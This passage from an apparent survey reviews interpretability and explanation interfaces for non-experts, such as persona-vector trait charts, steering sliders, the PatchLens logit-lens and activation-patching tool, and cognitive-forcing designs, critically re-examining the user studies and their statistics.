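Five participants found it uncomfortable to see the model's guesses, and seven worried about privacy, including the use of the guesses for targeted advertising. One pointed out that a poor user might have to click "low" to correct the dashboard. Still, participants strongly wanted to see the readings again (6.11 on a seven-point scale) and to use the controls (6.00). They were also significantly more willing to use the chatbot with the dashboard than without it. These ratings are weak evidence of benefit, and participants seem to have used the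 version without the dashboard first, which may have affected the comparison.

Participants who found stereotyped answers often trusted the chatbot less, much like people in the loan study who trusted a model less after noticing its bias. Ten participants linked their trust to whether the chatbot's guesses about them were correct. This is harder to justify, because a chatbot can guess someone's age correctly and still give bad travel advice.

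### Persona vectors, step by step

*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) describes a tool for people who create their own chatbots by writing a system prompt, the standing instructions that set the chatbot's personality. A prompt to "be supportive" may also make the chatbot sycophantic, meaning that it tends to tell users what they want to hear. The tool predicts such traits before the first message.

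It relies on persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to personality traits. The researchers made one for empathy in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model from 2024, as follows:

1. A second language model wrote five pairs of opposite system prompts, with one prompt in each pair asking for compassion and the other for detachment. It also wrote 40 questions, such as how to support a friend who has lost a job.
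2. Llama answered every question under every prompt, which gave 400 responses, and the software recorded the activations.
3. A third model rated the empathy in each response, and the researchers discarded responses that didn't fit their prompt.
4. The software averaged the activations of the empathetic responses and subtracted the average for the unempathetic ones. The result is the persona vector b.

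The researchers did the same for sociality, encouragement, humor, formality, toxicity, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up). Each trait has an opposite, so the chart has 16 labels.

To score a new system prompt, the tool takes the activation a at the prompt's last token and calculates how far it extends in the direction of b:

s = a·b/‖b‖

Here a·b means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results, and ‖b‖ is the length of b.

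Real activations have thousands of numbers, but suppose they had two. If the empathetic responses average (4, 5) and the unempathetic ones (1, 1), then b is (3, 4) and its length is √(9 + 16) = 5. The raw scores have different ranges for different traits, so the researchers rescaled them. They generated prompts that expressed each trait, or its opposite, as strongly as possible. They then divided positive scores by the highest score and negative scores by the size of the lowest. Suppose these are 8 and −2 for empathy:

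| System prompt | Activation a | Score s | Rescaled | Label on the chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm friend | (4, 2) | (12 + 8)/5 = 4 | 4/8 = 0.5 | 50% empathetic |
| Village doctor | (−4, 8) | (−12 + 32)/5 = 4 | 4/8 = 0.5 | 50% empathetic |
| Strict coach | (1, −2) | (3 − 8)/5 = −1 | −1/2 = −0.5 | 50% unempathetic |

The first two prompts get the same score despite very different activations, because s depends only on the part of the activation along b. The coach's raw score is a quarter as far from zero as the friend's, but both appear as 50% because each side of zero has its own scale.

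A score of zero is also not necessarily neutral. In this example, the average unempathetic response, (1, 1), scores 7/5 = 1.4, which the chart would show as 18% empathetic. Subtracting 3.9, the score of the point midway between the two averages, from every score would correct this, but the published formula doesn't include that step.

### The sunburst chart and how well the scores fit

The scores appear in a circular "sunburst" chart. Its inner ring groups the traits into desirable (green), potentially harmful (red) and neutral (gray). Its outer ring has a wedge for each trait, and higher scores extend the wedge further from the center. Hovering over a wedge shows the trait's definition, percentage and opposite. Karny and colleagues preferred a circle to a list because people tend to favor whatever comes first in a list.

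To test the scores, they had a language model write 25 system prompts for each trait, five at each level from 1 to 5. They then calculated R², the share of the variation in scores that the requested level accounts for:

| Trait | R² |
|---|---|
| Empathy, sociality, formality, humor, toxicity | 0.73 to 0.90 |
| Sycophancy, encouragement | 0.56 to 0.57 |
| Hallucination | 0.34 |

The requested level explains only about a third of the variation in hallucination scores. Karny and colleagues suggest that hallucination is hard to produce on demand, and that the model's refusals left fewer usable examples of unsafe traits. Two of the three safety warnings users see are thus among the least reliable parts of the chart, but the chart doesn't mark them as less reliable.

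These fits are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same test to choose which layer to read. More importantly, the test shows that a prompt written to be more empathetic usually gets a higher score, but it doesn't measure whether the chatbot's replies are then more empathetic. R² also stays the same if every score is shifted up or down by the same amount, so it can't show whether the scale's zero is in the right place.

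Shorter prompts also got more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning, so a user who only trims a prompt could see the wedges grow.

### A randomized study of 80 people

Karny and colleagues recruited 80 US adults online, aged 20 to 69, and asked them to create a chatbot for emotional support. Everyone wrote a system prompt and predicted the chatbot's traits. Forty-two people, chosen at random, saw the chart, while the other 38 saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone then had ten minutes to chat and could revise the prompt during that time.

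| Average | Without chart | With chart |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts written | 1.58 | 1.64 |
| Messages sent | 9.1 | 8.2 |
| Reached the character they wanted, from 1 to 7 | 5.97 | 6.21 |
| Trust in the chatbot, from 1 to 7 | 5.13 | 5.60 |

Only the difference in trust was statistically significant. The two groups' chatbots ended up with similar scores on every trait, and the groups felt equally able to predict unintended behavior. People who saw the chart still rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again at 6.05.

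The study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.63 standard deviations or more, so it may have missed smaller effects of the chart. The researchers give two other possible explanations: most sensible prompts produce an acceptable support chatbot, which left little to fix, and participants had only one short session, though several wanted more time. The researchers suggest harder tasks, longer studies and cognitive forcing, meaning prompts that make people stop and think. In this study, a useful chart could well have produced the same results as an unhelpful one.

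### Did people misjudge their chatbots?

Karny and colleagues report that participants misjudged 11 of the 15 trait labels in the analysis, which left out "toxic" because no prompt scored above zero on it. People expected more empathy, encouragement, honesty and humor than the scores indicated, and much less seriousness. The researchers call this an optimism bias and see it as a reason to give users such tools.

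The "true" values in this comparison were the tool's own scores. Nobody judged how empathetic or honest the chatbots' replies were. Several of the 11 errors also involve opposite traits, such as too much honesty and too little sycophancy, so they aren't separate findings.

People's predictions rose and fell with the scores for all 15 labels, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy, so participants could tell to some extent which prompts would score higher. Their apparent error was in the level of the scores, which depends on where the tool puts zero and how it rescales them. If zero is in the wrong place, everyone will appear biased in the same direction. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that converting ratings from a coarse scale may also have made people's predictions look too extreme.

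One participant's experience supports the chart. They had asked for honesty, saw that the chart gave it little weight, and then received false information from the chatbot. A fairer test would have people read the saved conversations and rate the traits without seeing any scores. The researchers could then check whether the chart or the participants' predictions matched those ratings better.

### Did the chart increase trust?

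People who saw the chart reported 0.46 standard deviations more trust after the chat (p = 4.2%). This was the only significant result among ten comparisons of questionnaire answers. Four of the ten compared answers given after the chat, and a Bonferroni correction for just those four would lower the significance threshold to 1.25%, so the result would no longer be significant.

The chart group had also reported somewhat more trust before seeing the chart, though not significantly. The change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44). Karny and colleagues interpret this as trust changing similarly in both groups but ending at different levels, and they attribute the final difference to the chart because the groups did not differ significantly at the start. But a starting difference too small to be significant can still carry over into the final ratings. The change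 in trust accounts for each person's starting point, and it provides no evidence that the chart had an effect.

More trust would not clearly have been good, since nobody checked whether the chatbots deserved it. *PaperTrail* (2026) reports a contrasting result for an interface that shows a chatbot's claims about scholarly papers alongside the supporting evidence. Its 26 participants trusted the chatbot 0.44 standard deviations less than with the ordinary interface, but they did not rely on its answers significantly less.

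### A chart that updates during the chat

A chatbot's behavior can change after the system prompt, as the conversation goes on. In the 2026 follow-up, Karny and colleagues used a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and recalculated six traits, which no longer included hallucination, after every message. The display highlights the trait that changed most and marks the message that caused the change. The fit to the requested levels improved to an R² of at least 0.90 for all six traits.

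The researchers randomly assigned 246 US adults to see no chart, a fixed chart computed from the system prompt, or the live chart. After chatting for ten minutes, participants rated the chatbot on each trait, and the researchers measured how far these ratings were from the average scores over the conversation. The ratings of people with either chart were closer than those of people without one, by 0.36 standard deviations, and the ratings of people with the live chart were closer than those of people with the fixed one, by 0.32. People without a chart became more confident that they could predict the chatbot, but people with either chart did not.

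Participants' judgments were again measured against the tool's own scores, which two of the three groups had seen. Karny and colleagues argue that participants couldn't simply copy the answer, because they had to judge the whole conversation. However, someone who watched the live chart could roughly average the numbers without learning anything about the chatbot's replies.

More seriously, the empathy score may not measure what people mean by empathy. In the first session, when nobody had a chart, people's ratings were further from the model's scores after ten minutes of chatting than before. The researchers conclude that reading the replies doesn't help people understand the model, but a flawed score could also explain the result.

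One participant rated a chatbot as maximally empathetic after a conversation about making friends and finding work as a narrator, although its empathy score was negative on every turn. By the study's measure, this was the largest possible error, yet the researchers themselves say that the replies seemed supportive. Another participant, who saw the fixed chart, found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring" although the chart showed mild empathy. The live score, hidden from this participant, had turned negative partway through, which agreed with the participant's judgment. Independent ratings of the conversations would show which case is more typical.

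### Sliders for getting a better answer

Five TalkTuner users said spontaneously that they preferred its controls to writing prompts. Two later studies compared steering with prompting directly.

Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Chatbots*, had 14 people ask for advice on gifts, trips, restaurants and recipes. Each task had one scale to steer along, such as budget to luxury. Participants tried a slider, a calibration step in which they chose between sample answers, an automatic version that learned from their comments, and ordinary prompting. The researchers estimated the preference expressed in each answer by comparing it with restaurant and business reviews, then correlated this with what participants had said they liked:

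| Control | Correlation with stated preference |
|---|---|
| Calibration | 0.59 |
| Slider | 0.46 |
| Automatic | 0.26 |
| Prompting only | 0.11 |

The first two correlations were statistically significant, but the calibration result is misleading because the calibrated setting had almost no relationship with the answers (0.04). In one case, calibration settled on "budget" by mistake, and the participant had to keep asking for more luxurious gifts. Some of the match therefore came from prompts that corrected the setting, so the slider's success is more convincing than calibration's.

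Participants were not significantly more satisfied with any of the three controls than with prompting, and they didn't feel more in control. Opinions differed widely, and some liked leaving the decision to the automatic version. That version also displayed what it had learned, which some participants wanted to be able to edit. Another felt judged when the guess was wrong, as some TalkTuner users had.

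*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) generates its scales automatically. A model writes 30 versions of a text, and the tool finds the directions in which the model's activations vary most. A language model names these directions, which become sliders such as "Formality" or "Urgency". Sixteen people who were used to writing prompts revised texts with the sliders and with ordinary prompts. They rated the sliders as less effort (a median of 2 out of 7, against 6 for prompts) and finished faster with them (3.2 minutes per task, against 5.7). They felt equally successful with both methods. Eleven of the 16 preferred the sliders, but a majority of that size could be due to chance.

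Fifteen participants disagreed that they would have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt. This suggests that such controls can be useful, since people can recognize a change they would not have thought to describe. But participants were close to neutral on whether each slider changed only what its label described. Both studies tested whether people could get text they liked, which they can do without learning how the model works.

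### From prototypes to products

No widely used chatbot appears to show users readings of its internal state. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) classifies 11 interfaces that work with a model's internals and finds only three for lay users: TalkTuner and the two versions of Neural Transparency. The team includes people who worked on all three. Most of the others serve researchers and auditors. One of these, the Assistant Axis demonstration on Neuronpedia, is open to the public and shows two chats, one of which limits how far the model can drift from its usual helpful character.

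A company that runs a chatbot could keep such readings to itself. Weaver cites the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's example of a car dealer's chatbot that estimates how much a customer is ready to spend. Zittrain argues that companies could share such guesses with users and let them correct mistakes. Huang and colleagues want users to have the right to see, correct and delete these guesses. They also warn that describing activations as what a model "believes" or "wants" encourages people to see it as a person.

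Users would still have to trust the provider to report the readings accurately. Karny and colleagues point out that a provider could make its chatbot look more honest by lowering the sycophancy score on the display.

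## Can non-experts run experiments on a model's internals?

TalkTuner's users could change a model's internal state, but only along scales that researchers had prepared. In an experiment, people choose for themselves what to change and compare the result with an unchanged run. Lincroft and colleagues designed PatchLens, a browser tool that lets people without training in machine learning do this. It combines two techniques that researchers normally run by writing code. The logit lens translates activations into words, and activation patching moves an activation from one prompt into another.

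### How the logit lens turns activations into words

A language model normally computes token probabilities only after its last layer. The logit lens applies the same step to earlier layers, as if the model ended there.

Each token in the vocabulary has its own fixed list of numbers w, which is as long as the activation h. The token's score is w·h, and its probability is

p = e^(w·h) / (the sum of e^(w·h) over all tokens)

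Suppose activations had two numbers and the vocabulary had three tokens. For a prompt about the Colosseum, the activation is (1, 2) at a middle layer and (3, 0) at the last one:

| Token | w | Middle layer: score | Middle layer: probability | Last layer: score | Last layer: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | (2, 0) | 2 | 9% | 6 | 95% |
| Italy | (0, 2) | 4 | 67% | 0 | under 1% |
| the | (1, 1) | 3 | 24% | 3 | 5% |

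The lens would show "Italy" at the middle layer and "Rome" at the last.

PatchLens arranges these readings in a grid, with a row for each token of the prompt and a column for each layer. Each cell shows the most probable token, and darker shading means a higher probability. Arrows connect each cell to the next layer. The last cell of the last row is the model's prediction for the next token. Clicking a cell lists its top ten tokens and highlights the earlier cells that could have influenced it. Large models have too many layers for one screen, so users can skip or fold some.

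A reading shows which words an activation comes closest to, not what the model will say. A word that ranks first at layer 10 can vanish by the last layer, and information the model needs later may not show up as a word at all. Readings are also less reliable for some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions for two model families, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. A "tuned" lens adds a correction but needs separate training for each model. Lincroft and colleagues chose the plain version, despite its lower accuracy, because it works on any model they can reach and needs no further explanation.

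### Moving "Paris" into the Colosseum prompt

The logit lens can't show whether the model uses the information in a cell. Activation patching tests this with three runs. In the main PatchLens example, the model is Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a large Meta model from 2024:

1. The model processes the source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and predicts "Paris". The software saves the activation for "Tower" at layer 20.
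2. The model processes the target prompt, "The Colosseum is in the city of", and predicts "Rome".
3. The model processes the target prompt again. This time, the software replaces the layer 20 activation for "um", the last piece of "Colosseum", with the saved one. The remaining layers run as usual, and the model predicts "Paris".

Users run an experiment by dragging a cell from the source grid onto the target grid at the same layer. A third grid then appears, with colors that mark the inserted cell and the later cells that changed. Before dragging, users can click the "Tower" cell and see that "France" ranks first and "Paris" third. Patching the cell shows that the answer depends on what the cell contains.

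The two prompts have to be nearly identical, or users can't tell which difference mattered. The answer should also be a single predictable token. If a prompt ends where a sentence could end, the model may predict a period. If the answer takes several tokens, the grid shows only a fragment of a word.

### What one patch does not prove

The Colosseum patch shows that one activation carried enough information to change one answer. It doesn't show that the model stores the location of the Eiffel Tower only at that spot, or that layer 20 matters for other landmarks. To test those claims, researchers repeat the patch across layers, positions and many pairs of prompts. The developers had checked beforehand that every pair in the tutorial worked. Even if they had picked this pair at random, one success in one attempt would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 100%.

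Some patches have a predictable result no matter where the model stores its knowledge. Moving the last cell of the last row always produces "Paris", because the model computes its prediction directly from that activation. Replacing "um" at the last layer never changes the answer, because there is no later layer to carry the information to the end of the prompt. A beginner could mistake the first result for a discovery and the second for evidence that the model doesn't use the word.

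A patch that changes nothing can help a researcher decide what to try next, but a beginner can't tell that result from a badly chosen prompt or a broken tool. Logit lens readings also need careful interpretation. In a course by Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, students use a code-free logit lens to examine whether a model passes through English when translating between two other languages. The lab then asks them what controls they would need before accepting such a finding.

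### Prepared experiments in the Patchscopes explorable

*Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* (Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) is an explorable, an interactive article in which readers change something and watch the result. It teaches Patchscopes, a more flexible kind of patching that Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) had proposed in a research paper. Patchscopes moves an activation into an "inspection prompt", which leads the model to describe what the activation contains.

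In the first example, the source prompt is "Diana, Princess of Wales". The inspection prompt lists names with short descriptions, such as "Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor", and ends with a placeholder, x. The software takes the activation for "Wales" at one layer and puts it in place of x at the first layer. The model continues the pattern by writing a description. Repeating this with the activation from each of the model's 40 layers shows at which layer the descriptions start to match the princess. For people, countries and other names in the article, this typically happens before layer 20.

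In the second example, the software tests for a particular fact by inserting the activation for "Spain" into a prompt about a country's largest city and checking whether "Madrid" appears in the output. The third example is an attempt to correct an error. A model may correctly answer that sushi comes from Japan and that Tokyo is Japan's largest city, yet fail when a question combines the two facts. Moving an activation from the end of the question to an earlier position can produce the right answer.

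A full description is easier to read than a list of likely tokens, but readers may also be more likely to believe it when it is wrong. Hussein and colleagues warn in a footnote that the model sometimes gives incorrect information about the name it is describing. They used another language model to score the descriptions of Diana and the other names against Wikipedia. They call their findings on the sushi-type questions "by no means conclusive".

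Readers can choose among layers and examples, but they can't enter their own prompts. This avoids the confusing failures that beginners run into with PatchLens, but it also means readers never have to design an experiment. The article reports no test of what readers learned.

### From a philosophy workshop to PatchLens

The workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students took place before Lincroft and colleagues designed PatchLens. The students used the logit lens on a smaller Llama model in a programming notebook, then explored questions of their own. Ten finished, and nine of those found something potentially interesting. For example, one tried a "roses are red" poem and saw near-rhyming fragments in the middle layers before the final rhyme appeared.

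Running the lens was easier for the students than designing an experiment. The student who wrote the poem had to rewrite the prompt before it worked, because the first version led to a common word that didn't rhyme. Another student generated so many variations that they didn't have time to read all the graphs. Several had trouble judging the results, and some said they trusted the lens because they trusted the instructors.

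Some students became more confident that they could explain how a model writes text, while others became less confident, mainly those who had started out most confident. One student with a computer science background wrote, "I think I understand a lot less about how LLMs work". Lincroft and colleagues interpret the drop as a more realistic self-assessment, since the same students were making competent observations. That is plausible, but the workshop had no comprehension test to confirm it.

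These problems shaped the design:

| Problem in the workshop | Response in PatchLens |
|---|---|
| Students couldn't connect the heat map to the model's layers | A grid of words, with arrows from layer to layer |
| Simple questions required code | Clicking and dragging |
| Students wanted to know whether the model used what the lens showed | Activation patching |
| Students struggled to plan experiments | Guided lessons with tested prompts and optional hints |
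| Students expected the model to behave like a chatbot | An introduction that explains the differences |

The last problem had taken up much of the session. Students who had seen only a model's finished replies were confused that it also makes a prediction after every token of the user's prompt.

Ten philosophy students from a later group tried the first complete version for two hours, after a short introduction by an instructor. Nine filled in the System Usability Scale, and their average score was 51.9, well below the benchmark of 68. Individual scores ranged from 32.5 to 75. With nine people, the average is imprecise, but participants also identified specific faults in their comments. They couldn't navigate the tool without outside help, so the developers added a walkthrough of the controls. Several had forgotten the difference between the lens and patching, so the developers expanded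 the tutorial. Two lost confidence in the tool when a space at the end of a prompt produced misleading output, and the software now removes such spaces.

Two students found the screen crowded, but the developers kept the dense grid so that users could follow a prediction through all the layers at once. They also rejected a request to let users patch several cells at a time, because they thought this would make the results harder to understand.

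### Transformer Explainer and its trial

Lincroft and colleagues tested the revised version against Transformer Explainer, a free website that teaches how language models are built. Cho, Kim and colleagues described the site's design in *Transformer Explainer* (2024) and published a trial of it in 2026. The site runs GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in the user's browser. A diagram shows bands of numbers flowing from the prompt through the parts of the model to the next token. Users can click a part to see its calculations, and a 20-page guide leads them through the diagram.

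Users can enter their own text and change settings such as temperature, T. The model divides each token's score by T before calculating the probabilities, so a low T makes likely tokens more dominant and a high T evens out the probabilities. For the prompt "Data visualization empowers users to", one low setting gives "visualize" a probability of 73% and "easily" 2%, compared with 22% and 19% at a much higher setting. The display helps correct the common idea that temperature is a "creativity" control.

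The trial compared the site with a blog post and a video on the same concepts. The 90 participants said they were interested in generative AI and did not understand how it works, but 30% had a background in computer science or information technology. Each person studied one of the three for up to 45 minutes and then answered seven multiple-choice questions without looking back at the material.

People who had used the site answered 73.3% of the questions correctly, significantly more than either of the other groups (p = 0.021 for each comparison). These tests were one-sided, so they checked only whether the site's users did better. Two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values to 0.042, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. People who had watched the video rated their understanding about as high as the site's users did but scored lower. The site's users did relatively poorly on questions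 about the one part of the model that has no interactive display of its own. This fits the idea that interaction helped, although that part may simply be harder to understand.

Cho and colleagues excluded 38 of the original 128 participants, mainly for not paying attention. They did this after random assignment, so the remaining groups may have differed in ways that affected the scores. Participants took no knowledge test beforehand and no later test of what they remembered. The trial is good evidence that the site helps motivated beginners answer questions immediately after a session, but it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

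### PatchLens against Transformer Explainer

Lincroft and colleagues recruited people online who had no formal background in AI and were at least moderately interested in how it works. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two tools and analyzed the results of 61 people, 32 of whom had used PatchLens. After the session, participants answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text.

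| | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Self-rated understanding, from 1 to 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |
| Added to one of the tool's examples | 18 of 32 | 14 of 29 |
| Mental demand, from 0 to 10 (median) | 7 | 8 |

The difference in correct answers between PatchLens and Transformer Explainer users was −1.22 (95% confidence interval −2.78 to 0.34). Transformer Explainer's users may therefore have known almost three more answers, or there may be no difference between the groups. PatchLens is unlikely to have an advantage of more than about a third of a question. The difference is also smaller than the study could reliably detect, so the result is inconclusive.

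PatchLens users rated their understanding slightly higher but answered fewer questions correctly. Neither difference was significant, but the pattern resembles the overconfidence that Kaur and colleagues found among data scientists reading importance charts.

The difference in prompts is much too large to be due to chance. PatchLens users wrote 78 different prompts from scratch, while Transformer Explainer's users wrote one, and nearly all their other prompts just added words to the site's opening sentence. People in Cho and colleagues' trial rated entering their own text among the most useful features, so evidently people won't necessarily write a prompt just because they can.

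PatchLens users also reported less mental demand (p = 0.009), a difference that remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for the study's four measures of experience. PatchLens averaged 59.1 on the System Usability Scale, which is higher than in the pilot but below the benchmark of 68. The two groups of users were too different to attribute the increase to the redesign. Transformer Explainer also scored below the benchmark.

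In written comments, the two groups mentioned different difficulties:

| Difficulty | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding or using a control | 34% | 10% |
| Understanding what the display shows | 38% | 24% |
| Jargon or missing background knowledge | 9% | 45% |
| General confusion | 6% | 34% |

Lincroft and colleagues conclude that PatchLens users struggled with the interface and Transformer Explainer users with the material. The figures for controls and jargon support this. But the most common difficulty with PatchLens was understanding what its rows, layers and cells mean, which is partly a difficulty with the material because each cell stands for an activation. PatchLens also teaches fewer technical terms, so its users had less jargon to complain about. The comments were short, and the two people who classified them often disagreed before settling on a classification.

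### How far the trial can be trusted

The trial didn't test participants' knowledge at the start, so it can't show whether either group learned anything. Both groups scored well above the 3.25 correct answers expected from guessing, but 52 of the 61 participants already used generative AI several times a week and may have known some of the answers.

The groups also differed before the session. Transformer Explainer's users were more interested in learning about AI, by 0.67 standard deviations, while PatchLens users had seen more about AI in the media and used AI more often. Adjusting for two of these differences left the gap almost unchanged, at 1.28 questions, but including the six people the researchers had excluded shrinks it to 0.54.

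One test question was unfair to PatchLens users. Three of its four answers, including the correct one, mention the model's "weights", a term that Transformer Explainer teaches and the PatchLens tutorial never uses. Without that question, the gap is 0.91 out of 12. But Lincroft and colleagues wrote the test alongside their own tutorial, so the other questions may have favored PatchLens.

The large difference in prompts is partly explained by the PatchLens tutorial, where each of the nine lessons suggests that learners try a prompt of their own. Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already in place. Many people also reused the form of an example. One lesson has the user claim to have mentioned a favorite color earlier, to show that the model has access only to what is in the prompt. A participant sensibly adapted this to "What is my mother's name again? I told you yesterday". This suggests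 that people can apply an experiment to new content once they have seen how it works, but it is weaker evidence that they could invent an experiment.

The trial also provides little evidence about patching in particular. The researchers counted prompts but not patches, and one participant who had spent a long time dragging cells wrote, "I don't think I got it to work". None of the 13 questions covered what a reading or a patch proves. Researchers could test whether people understand this by showing them the Colosseum result and asking whether it means that layer 20 stores the locations of landmarks.

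Eidt and Feldhus gave participants a comprehension test on displays of a model's internals. Even novices got 95% right, but the 18 participants were computer science students who had AI-written explanations to help them.

Nobody knows whether experience with PatchLens makes people better at using chatbots. Lincroft and colleagues cite conflicting evidence from short courses on how language models work. After one course, people followed wrong advice from ChatGPT as often as before and ignored correct advice more often, but students who took a two-hour workshop became better at judging its answers.

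### Why scores fell on the language-model topic

An earlier and much larger study seems to suggest that language models are an unusually hard topic to teach. *Thinking Like a Scientist* (Zhao, Michal and colleagues, 2025) assigned 605 US adults to one of four topics: language models, fairness, diversity, or how datasets reflect their makers' views. For each topic, about 50 people used one of Google's explorables, about 50 read the same content as a PDF, and about 50 got no lesson. In the language-model explorable, readers remove a word from a sentence and see which words a model would put there.

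Participants used the explorable, read the PDF, or had no lesson, and all of them answered questions about an AI scenario before and after. On the language-model topic, scores fell in all three groups. The fall was statistically significant for the explorable and PDF groups (p = 0.01 for both) but not for the group that had no lesson (p = 0.11). Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models are less intuitive because they work with probabilities. Lincroft and colleagues suggest that the problem may lie in how tools present the models.

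A simpler explanation is that the questions before and after were different, and the second set may have been harder. The first asked about a withdrawn model that summarized scientific papers, and the second about a lawyer who uses a chatbot to draft a court brief. Neither has much to do with filling in a missing word. The fairness results show how much the choice of questions could matter. People who got no lesson on fairness improved from 39% to 75%, more than people who used the explorable (47% to 77%). Those without a lesson are unlikely to have learned that much from taking a test, so the second set of fairness questions was probably easier.

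Changes within a group are therefore poor evidence about any of the lessons. Comparing final scores is fairer because everyone on a topic answered the same questions. Across the four topics, after adjustment for first scores, people who had used an explorable did not do significantly better than those who had read a PDF or had no lesson. On questions about the other topics, they did better than people who had no lesson, but not significantly better than the PDF readers.

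On the language-model topic, people's ratings of their own AI literacy rose from 3.56 to 3.77 out of 5 after they used the explorable, even though their scores fell.

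## Do guidance, plain text and conversation help more than charts alone?

PatchLens and importance charts both left many people unsure what the display meant. Designers have tried to fix this by guiding people through a display, putting explanations into words, and letting people ask questions in a chat. These additions often help people find answers, but there is much weaker evidence that they help people decide when to follow a model. In one large experiment, both a dashboard and a chat made people worse at rejecting bad advice.

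### One explanation at a time

Showing explanations in stages should spare beginners from having to take in several unfamiliar charts at once. Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Without Code*, tested this on DashAI, an open-source platform where people train models without programming. It offers three explanations:

- A partial dependence plot shows how predictions change as the value in one column changes.
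- Permutation importance shuffles the values in one column and measures how much worse the model performs.
- SHAP divides a single prediction among the columns.

Ten novices and ten machine-learning experts took part. Half of each group worked through the three explanations one at a time, and the other half generated and read them together. At least 80% of participants completed each of the five explanation tasks, and SHAP was the hardest.

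Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two versions (p = 0.38). But with ten people per version, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more, so it provides very little evidence about whether staging works. It also didn't test comprehension. PatchLens's guided lessons are another form of staging, but its trial compared whole tools, so it can't isolate the lessons' effect.

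Novices tended to rate the explanations more highly than experts did (p = 0.082). They rated accuracy highly, though they probably couldn't judge it. Abarca and colleagues also report that the explanations made people feel more confident in the system and better able to predict it. But everyone in the study saw the explanations, so there was no comparison group.

### Deciding before seeing the model's answer

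Cognitive forcing interrupts quick judgments. Doctors do this with checklists and deliberate pauses before a diagnosis. With an AI system, the most direct version makes users commit to their own answer before they see the model's.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people rarely examine each explanation, because that takes effort. Instead, they form a general impression of how competent the AI is, and the mere presence of an explanation can improve that impression.

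To test this, the researchers showed photos of meals to US crowd workers and analyzed the answers of 199 of them. Participants had to remove the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a similar-tasting replacement. A simulated AI suggested replacements and correctly identified the ingredient to remove 75% of the time. Two ordinary displays showed its suggestion and explanation immediately. Three forcing designs delayed them: one showed them only on request, one after a 30-second wait, and one after the participant had given an answer, which they could then change. Each participant used two versions, chosen at random from these five, one with no AI, and three others whose results the researchers don't report.

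| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Ordinary displays | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

Forcing significantly reduced over-reliance but undid less than half of the damage. People without AI still did far better on the questions the AI got wrong.

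Forcing barely changed accuracy over all the questions, which suggests that it made people less accurate when the AI was right. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, and a rough calculation from the averages suggests that on the rest, people were right about 72% of the time with the ordinary displays and about 67% of the time with the forcing designs. The difference may be due to chance. If it is real, forcing made people somewhat more skeptical of good advice as well as bad.

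The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that committing to an answer works better than waiting 30 seconds.

Buçinca and colleagues also describe a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it. People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64), but they didn't trust or like them significantly less. The other evidence is that people who trusted or liked a system more did worse when it was wrong, a correlation that could reflect differences between people as well as between designs.

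The evidence is mixed on a related worry, that forcing mostly helps people who enjoy effortful thinking. On questions the AI got wrong, these people chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement 11% of the time with forcing, up from 2%. The rise for everyone else, from 3% to 6%, was not significant. But the two groups gained almost equally on the easier measure of finding the right ingredient, from 8% to 29% for people who enjoy effortful thinking and from 9% to 26% for everyone else.

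These results may not carry over to every task. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites later work in which cognitive forcing made people defer to a system more, and mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can add to people's mental load and worsen their performance.

### Caveats beside the result

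Caveats are a milder form of guidance because users can ignore them. In the meal experiment, one of the two ordinary displays added a line stating the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever the AI was uncertain. It did no better on any measure than the display without the line. Ethical warnings also had little effect on the analysts who read interactive model cards.

### Redrawing the chart to check a reading

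Guidance can also respond to what a user thinks a chart shows. Nuthalapati, Hinds and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing XAI Interpretation through a Reverse Mapping from Insights to Visualizations*, built a prototype that does this for SHAP charts:

1. The user types an observation about the chart.
2. A language model, GPT-4o, classifies it as a statement about a value, a correlation or a comparison, and fills in a template. If something is missing, the user picks it from a menu.
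3. The software highlights the relevant part of the chart and fades the rest. If another kind of chart would suit the claim better, it draws that as well.

In one example, a user looks at a scatter plot for a model that predicts diabetes progression and writes that blood pressure contributes to increased progression "in most patients". The software restates this as a checkable claim that more patients have a positive attribution for blood pressure than a negative one. It then charts the two groups separately, and the negative group is visibly larger, so the user was wrong.

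Two counts in plain text would have answered the question faster. The check also covers only the model's attributions, not how blood pressure affects patients.

Twenty-five people tried the prototype online. They rated their experience of machine learning at 3.16 out of 6 on average, although the most common answer was 1. Most (84%) called the redrawn charts "very helpful". When people had missed an error in a statement, they caught it 56% of the time after seeing the redrawn chart, but nobody measured how often they would have caught it by looking at the original chart again.

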